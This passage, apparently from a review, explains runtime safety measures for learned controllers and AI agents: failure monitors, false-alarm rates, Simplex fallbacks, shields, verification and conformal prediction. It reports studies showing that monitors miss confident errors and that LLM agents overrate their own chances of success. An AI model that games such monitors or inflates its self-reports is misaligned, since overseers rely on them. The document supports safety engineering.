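| Large task set, new combinations | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| Large task set, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
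| Physical robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

By this standard, both monitors miss about half or more of the failures on new tasks and about three-quarters on a physical robot. Gemini, a language model, estimated from the videos when each failure began, so some of the start times may be wrong.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured more directly how late alarms come. They saved the simulator's state throughout each run, restarted several times from every saved point, and looked for the last point from which the robot still had about an even chance of success. One policy failed 66 times. Only 14 of these failures had such a point if the robot carried on, typically at step 44 of 220. If it let go, backed away and tried again, 33 of them did, typically at step 64. The monitor that measures lack of movement caught 88% of the failures, but its average alarm came at step 133.

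In failures where both times were known and the robot carried on, every monitor tested raised its alarm too late more than half the time. This was partly because, with this policy, the opportunity often ended so early that an alarm at a random moment would have missed it about 73% of the time.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor on a physical robot doing a stove task caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. Its alarm came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. But only about two seconds passed in the recordings between the start of a failure and the operator's intervention, so the monitor typically detected a failure at about the time it began. The sample is also so small that one false alarm in eight runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 50%.

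A monitor might gain time by evaluating an action before the robot carries it out. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector of current failures with a network that predicts where the proposed action will lead. Such warnings, like the forecasts robots use to compensate for delay, depend on how predictable the surroundings are.

### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds, and few drivers would leave it switched on. To reduce the rate to one false alarm every ten hours, the chance per check would have to fall to about 0.0003%.

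The usual remedy is to require several alarms in a row. But false alarms tend to persist, because whatever caused the first, such as glare, is probably still there a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next check, the 36 false alarms an hour come in about 3.6 bursts, 81% of which last at least three checks. Requiring three in a row would then leave about three false alarms an hour, compared with about one in 28,000 hours if they were independent. The rule also delays each real alarm by 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels four metres.

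The meaning of an alarm depends on how common failures are. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a run with an alarm will fail:

P(failure | alarm) = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is the share of runs that fail, *d* is the share of failures that cause an alarm, and *f* is the share of successful runs that cause one. If a monitor catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs, 64% of its alarms are correct when one run in ten fails. If the agent improves until one run in a hundred fails, only 14% are correct. The false alarm rate therefore has to fall as the agent improves, or people will learn to ignore the alarms.

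False-alarm rates can also be much higher in use than in calibration. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' tests, a monitor modelled on SAFE had a target rate of 5% but averaged 26.5% on new tasks. When each alarm makes the robot start over, even an otherwise perfect detector wastes more time than it saves if it raises false alarms in more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs.

Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate VLA-TuG to meet targets for false alarms and early detection together, and the procedure gives no threshold when the data can't support both. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 trials, depending on the target. When the procedure gave a threshold, the false-alarm target held every time on familiar tasks and in 40 to 86% of trials on new ones. A conventional method always gave a threshold but met its target on new tasks in at most 21% of trials. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies another approach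 to changed conditions, training and calibrating the monitor on deliberately altered scenes.

### Can an agent judge its own chances?

Asking a language-model agent how likely it is to succeed is much easier than building a monitor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model attempted each task. Another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before the attempt, during it and after seeing the result. In another condition, the researchers told the second copy to look for bugs in the finished work before estimating. The table shows the average estimates as percentages.

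| Model | Actual success | Before | A quarter through | Three-quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Almost all the estimates are far too high, and the exceptions are less promising than they seem. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its attempts and GPT's during 71%, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. An engineer who stopped every attempt in which confidence dropped would also stop attempts that would have succeeded.

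Estimates of success are useful as a warning only if failures get lower estimates than successes. A model that answered "35%" to every question would match GPT's success rate exactly without identifying a single failure. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, estimates made before the attempt scored 0.53 to 0.64 at telling failures from successes, and those made afterwards scored 0.51 to 0.58. The earlier estimates did slightly better for all three models, although they used less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer, but with 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

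Looking for bugs made the estimates less inflated but roughly doubled the cost per task. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad work by the same amount, so a simple statistical correction would have done better. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered the estimates for bad work more, as a useful check should, but those differences could be due to chance.

The experiment covers only programming, and its models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Newer models may judge themselves better. The reviews took many steps, so an agent with only seconds to act couldn't use them.

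### Errors made without any doubt

A monitor that measures uncertainty can't catch an error that the agent makes with confidence. For example, the policy described earlier mistakes concrete for a plastic bag whenever the sun is low. If its training data included many images with a low sun, the input will resemble that data. An ensemble trained on the same images will probably make the same mistake, and the mistake will persist from frame to frame, so the monitor will detect neither disagreement nor instability.

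Ma and colleagues' results show this in robots. π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, with each new plan closely matching the last. π0-FAST more often swings its arm about. Monitors trained only on signs of unstable, frozen or violent movement scored 73 and 76 at identifying the moments of failure in π0-FAST's new tasks. With π0 they scored 31 and 42, which is worse than chance.

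Agreement between models can be equally misleading. Before the programming tasks began, the three models Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed in 87% of cases on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. After looking for bugs, the models agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

Catching a confident error requires evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation. Testing can provide some of this evidence. Li and colleagues, for example, checked separately whether a model had read a situation correctly and whether it chose the right action. In operation, Sentinel supplements its check for unstable plans with a vision-language model that examines video of the robot and judges whether the task is progressing. This can catch a robot that is doing the wrong thing with stable plans, but a large model takes time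 to run and may misread the scene as the agent did. A separate sensor with simpler software is faster and less likely to share the error. The Uber car in Tempe had Volvo's emergency braking system, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

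## How can the harm from a wrong or late decision be bounded?

An alarm reduces harm only if a safer action follows in time. The Simplex architecture provides that action by pairing a controller that nobody has proved safe, such as a learned one, with a fallback controller simple enough to check thoroughly. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports that engineers first proposed the architecture for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and that the fallback typically halts the machine or performs another simple, safe operation.

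### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

A monitor decides which controller is in charge. In one version that Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, each control step works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state to which that action would lead.
3. Starting from the predicted state, the monitor simulates the fallback controller to check that it could still bring the system to safety.
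4. If it could, the proposed action goes ahead. If not, the fallback controller takes over immediately.

Because the monitor checks the next state and not the current one, the system never enters a state from which the fallback can't recover. This holds whatever the learned controller proposes, so nobody has to understand how the controller works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for controllers built on large general-purpose models.

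The system has to switch to the fallback inside the "recovery region", the term *Certified Control* (2021) uses for the states from which the fallback can always regain control. Waiting until a safety limit is broken would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and its fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s². Stopping takes 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, the car can travel for 11.25 metres, or 0.75 seconds, before it has to brake. Perception, monitoring and switching must fit into that time. The table shows how fast the car hits the obstacle if they don't, and what happens on a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s².

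| Delay before full braking | Impact speed, dry road | Impact speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | No impact | No impact |
| 0.75 s | Just stops | 8.7 m/s |
| 0.85 s | 4.2 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1.00 s | 6.7 m/s | 10.2 m/s |
| 1.50 s | 11.6 m/s | 12.8 m/s |

On the dry road, a decision made a tenth of a second late leads to a collision at about 15 km/h. A monitor that checks ten times a second and requires three alarms in a row uses 0.2 of the 0.75 seconds allowed. On the wet road, the allowance is only 0.125 seconds, so that monitor would always be too late.

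The guarantee therefore depends on the monitor's model of the car and the road. On a wet road, a monitor that assumes dry-road braking will switch to the fallback at the last moment that would be safe on a dry one, and the car will hit the obstacle at 8.7 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that require the fallback to succeed under every disturbance in a given range. Such a monitor handles the wet road if the range includes wet-road braking, but it also intervenes more often when nothing is wrong.

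The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters follows the Simplex scheme, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. An important question for the system was how much early intervention people would accept. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

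The requirements for Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Starting that late keeps pilots from switching the system off, but it leaves less than 1.5 seconds of margin for errors in the aircraft's position or the terrain map.

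The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If the learned controller resumes as soon as the danger seems to have passed, ambiguous evidence can make the two controllers alternate, much as the labels did in Tempe. A latched system avoids this by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person assessing the problem.

### When the monitor misreads the same scene

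A monitor can protect the system only from dangers that it detects. If it gets its list of obstacles from the learned controller's perception, it will approve driving into anything that perception missed. Giving the monitor a separate sensor helps to the extent that the sensor and the controller's perception fail on different occasions. Suppose the learned controller misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle once in 100,000 cases. But if darkness or fog makes the monitor miss half of the obstacles that the controller misses, both miss the same obstacle once in 2,000 cases.

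In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) worked out which of the learned part's outputs a monitor can use without losing its guarantee. Their monitor applies simple geometry to measurements from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Earlier work proved that this method detects every obstacle tall enough for its distance, and this sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

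According to their analysis, the monitor may use an output that is independent of the learned obstacle detector, such as lane positions. It must not use anything the detector relies on, such as a shared first stage of image processing, because one fault there could disable both the monitor and the detector.

A monitor that doesn't know the lanes and can only stop the car will also stop it for obstacles in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a simulator by making the learned driver fail to detect a parked obstacle, with ten runs per condition. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it every time without a monitor and never with one. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished its route in one run with the stop-only monitor and in seven when the monitor had lane positions.

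The guarantee holds only when the sensors work and obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it would not have covered the woman crossing the road in Tempe. "Unconnected" here means only that neither output feeds into the other. In the test, one network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same sensor data, so glare might still corrupt both at once. Bansal and colleagues' formulas show that when both are wrong, using the lane positions can make the car less safe than the stop-only monitor would.

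A stale or failed signal can also mislead a monitor, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend a further check that stops the system from acting on one. Auto GCAS, for example, must not start a recovery when a subsystem it depends on has failed. This keeps it from flying a healthy aircraft into the ground, but leaves the pilot without its protection during the failure.

### When no default is safe

Simplex works only if a safe course exists from every state the system can reach. A slow car can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback may be to circle in clear air. A spacecraft's fallback may be an orbit that keeps it away from other craft.

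In complex environments, the fallback may need to be too sophisticated for anyone to prove safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace the advance proof. In one of their case studies, neural-network controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the groups of F-16s they controlled did not collide. Hobbs and colleagues explain that an unreliable fallback can be good enough because the system follows the last plan that passed the check if the fallback fails to produce a new safe one.

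A stored plan is also a good fallback when the agent misses a deadline. The system then defaults to an action the monitor has already approved, rather than repeating the agent's last action. But the plan can go out of date too, if another road user does something it didn't allow for.

Sometimes every available action may do harm. Stopping is dangerous on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway, and Cruise's taxi in San Francisco dragged a woman because it was designed to pull over after a side impact. Then the designer can only rank the possible harms, and a safety proof will cover only the harms the designer thought of.

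Avoiding such states is better, which for a car usually means slowing down early. For example, a parked van might limit a car's view to 12 metres. If the car needs half a second to start braking and then brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop within that distance only from speeds up to about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h). A monitor could enforce that limit before anyone steps out, without having to recognise a pedestrian.

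For a language-model agent, doing nothing is often a safe default. Where it isn't, designers can sometimes make the action reversible. An agent asked to delete "the old backups" can instead move them to a holding folder for a month, which gives the user time to notice if it chose the wrong ones. Neither approach helps much in a live auction, where doing nothing forfeits the item and a winning bid can't be withdrawn.

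### Blocking individual actions

Simplex replaces the learned controller when danger is close. A shield leaves the learned controller running but blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state. Designers can find those actions by working backwards from the states that count as failures. They block every action that leads to a failure state, count any state with no permitted actions left as a failure too, and repeat until nothing changes.

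For example, a warehouse robot might approach the edge of a loading dock at three squares per step. It can change its speed by at most one before each move. If it brakes as hard as it can, it moves two squares, then one, then none, so it needs three free squares to stop. If it has five, keeping its speed would leave only two, so the shield blocks that action, as well as speeding up. Slowing down would leave three squares at a speed of two, and the robot would then need only one to stop.

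*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced the method for learning agents, reports that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all its tests. Shielding's main drawback is that someone must supply at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe and when.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relax this requirement with a shield that uses a range for each probability. If experience shows that the robot's wheels slip on between 1% and 4% of steps, the robot has to be safe enough at the worst value in that range. They proved that the shield permits every policy that meets this standard and no others. The ranges can be estimated from sampled experience, but they are right only with high probability and may be wrong if the floor changes afterwards.

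Time pressure makes a shield less reliable when the shield's information is old. If its reading of the robot's position is one step out of date, the robot has two free squares instead of five, and no action can stop it in time. The shield has to use the actions already under way to work out where the robot might be now, and start blocking earlier. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) cites separate work on shields for delayed observations and for states that the agent can only partly observe.

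When evidence is ambiguous, a shield may block every action available to the agent. A shield that doesn't know which state the agent is in has to block every action that would be unsafe in at least one of the possible states. If a car can't tell concrete from a plastic bag and can only brake hard or drive on, the shield blocks both, because each is unsafe in one of the two cases. The car needs a third option that the shield can permit, such as slowing down gently.

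### Proving what a small network will do

Shields and fallback controllers treat the learned part as a black box, while formal verification proves properties of the network itself for every input in a given range.

For example, suppose a network has a single unit that computes 2*x* − 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. When *x* is between 0 and 1, its output never exceeds 1. The output is zero up to *x* = 0.5, and above that it is 2*x* − 1, which is at most 1. These two cases prove the bound for infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing individual inputs could do.

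Many neural networks consist of units like this one. Since each unit has two cases, ten units have up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this exponential growth limits the size of the networks the solvers can handle.

The Reluplex algorithm reduced the problem by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. *Reluplex* (2017) reports that the algorithm could handle networks ten times as large as earlier methods could. The main test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, which *DeepSafe* (2017) describes as the next generation of collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft, with a family of neural networks as its controllers.

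ACAS Xu is still a benchmark in the annual competition for verification tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) listed 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on what each layer of the network can output. When those limits are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into cases.

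Verification benchmarks now include image classifiers far larger than the first verified networks, but the questions are narrow. A typical question is whether any small change to one image could change the network's answer. A proof for that image doesn't cover other images, and the unchanged answer may still be wrong. Verification tools can take minutes on each question, and Bansal and colleagues still consider the methods too slow for the large networks in driverless cars.

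A proof also covers only the numbers that enter the network. If the sensors place another aircraft 5 kilometres away when it is 1 kilometre away, the network will respond as it was proved to at 5 kilometres. The proof also doesn't show that the answer will arrive before the aircraft have moved. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification tools reason with exact numbers while computers round them, so a result very close to a limit may come out differently in use. Verification is done beforehand and takes no time in operation, which makes it well suited to a small network that serves as a monitor or fallback.

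### Asking when more than one answer is plausible

Nobody can prove much about a large language model in this way, but statistics can limit how often it acts on a wrong choice. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction, the method robot monitors use to set alarm thresholds, to decide when a robot should consult a person. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.

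To calibrate KnowNo, the researchers collect *N* example situations and label the right option in each. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. For a permitted error rate *ε*, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and set *q* to the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. In a new situation, the prediction set contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help.

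With 99 examples and a permitted error rate of 10%, *q* is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.75, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.25. Suppose a user asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal one 0.40, both are in the set and the robot asks which one the user means. If a single bowl gets 0.90, the robot goes ahead.

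The prediction set contains the right option in at least 90% of new situations, on average over possible sets of examples. Like the monitors' false-alarm limit, this guarantee comes from ranking the new score among the old ones, so it holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Ren and colleagues also used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list. Its plans still met the 85% target, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

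If a robot got each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores each example by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

The table shows results from two tests on physical robots, compared with a robot that always carried out the likeliest option.

| Test | Target | Plan correct | Task completed | Asked for help |
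|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Sorting food, never asks | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen tasks, never asks | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans, but to do so in the sorting test it asked for help at least once in nearly every trial. In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because the guarantee doesn't cover dropping things. The guarantee also assumes that the robot perceives objects correctly and that people answer its questions correctly. Wrong answers to a tenth of the kitchen questions could raise the failure rate by as much as 6.7 percentage points.

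### Ninety per cent overall and none where it matters

A more serious limitation is that the 90% is an average over all situations. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 situations are ambiguous. If the prediction set contains the right option in 900 of the 950 clear situations (94.7%) and in none of the ambiguous ones, overall coverage is still 90%. This can happen when a model assigns high confidence to the wrong reading of an ambiguous request. The set then contains only the wrong option, and the robot carries it out without asking.

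Designers could calibrate separately for ambiguous situations, but the agent would then have to recognise them, which it may fail to do. A 99% guarantee would also require at least 99 ambiguous examples, and if only 5% of situations are ambiguous, designers would have to label about 2,000 situations to find that many.

When a language model can decline to answer, a guarantee can limit either the share of all questions it answers wrongly or the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets eight of them wrong. It has answered only 8% of all the questions wrongly, but 40% of its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the second figure is more useful and designs its guarantee around correctness among the answers given. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable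 Alignment Guarantees* (2026) has the same aim.

No method can make an unreliable model reliable without making it decline often. According to a result by Kotte, cited in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a model that is wrong with probability *μ* must decline at least a share (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*) of the questions to reach a target error rate of *α*. For example, a model that is wrong 30% of the time must decline at least 26% of questions to bring its error rate down to 5%. This minimum assumes that the model declines only questions it would have got wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* concerns models that turn questions into database queries, and argues that the reported risk depends on how the researchers label an answer as correct.

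These recent methods mostly deal with single answers, where the situation doesn't change while the system decides. They are starting to appear in work on agents. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in companies, cites both KnowNo and conformal prediction for language models. But a guarantee calibrated on questions without a time limit doesn't account for the time that declining or asking for help takes.

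### When conditions change after calibration

All the guarantees above require new situations to resemble the examples. A robot calibrated in one kitchen may have no guarantee in another.

Online versions of conformal prediction keep adjusting the threshold. With a target error rate of 10%, each mistake might move the threshold nine steps towards caution and each correct decision move it back one. The threshold then settles where one decision in ten is wrong, even if the data have changed. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) develops a method of this general kind for language models that get only limited feedback on their answers and may face data that shift in the worst possible way.

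This method protects the long-run average but not the next decision. If a change in conditions calls for 90 notches more caution, the agent has to make at least ten mistakes before the threshold moves far enough. Ten wrong answers may be tolerable from a chatbot, but a car can't be allowed ten collisions to learn that the road is icy. The method also needs to know which decisions were wrong, and an agent that deleted the wrong folder may not find out for months.

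### When the person has only seconds

Asking a person for help works only if they have time to understand the situation. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) uses 519 average takeover times from earlier experiments on drivers taking over from automated cars. The times were measured from the request, or from the event that called for a takeover, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. They range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and all but one are 8.7 seconds or less. Each is an average over a group of drivers, so some drivers must have taken longer.

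Even the fastest group would have used almost all of the 0.75 seconds in the braking example, not counting the time the car needs to detect the obstacle. So a driver who isn't already watching the road can't serve as the fallback in that case.

*Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving* describes a more generous simulator test. The car was travelling at 25 metres per second when the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary truck. The request to take over came 100 metres before the truck, which gave the driver four seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² would stop the car in 52 metres, leaving 1.9 seconds to react. The driver's task, however, was to change into a lane with a car every 50 metres.

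In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers with less time reacted sooner but handled the car more violently and took over less well. The researchers attribute this to having too little time to take in the surrounding traffic. The whole takeover, including getting the car back under control, took longer in more urgent situations. A quick first reaction is therefore weak evidence of a safe takeover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier research, which found that mental load and understanding of the situation also affect how well drivers take over.

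*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of experiments on these transitions, found that drivers tend to take longer to resume control when they have been doing something else, especially something mentally demanding. Giving everyone much more warning has a drawback, though. According to the published version of the review, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

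A stopped car can give a person as long as they need to answer a question, but time alone doesn't guarantee a good answer. The Waymo car in Austin was stopped when it sent its question to a remote assistant, who still answered wrongly. The car could have stayed where it was until the bus switched off its lights, whatever the assistant said. A rule requiring this would have worked without a correct answer, as long as the car could reliably detect the lights.
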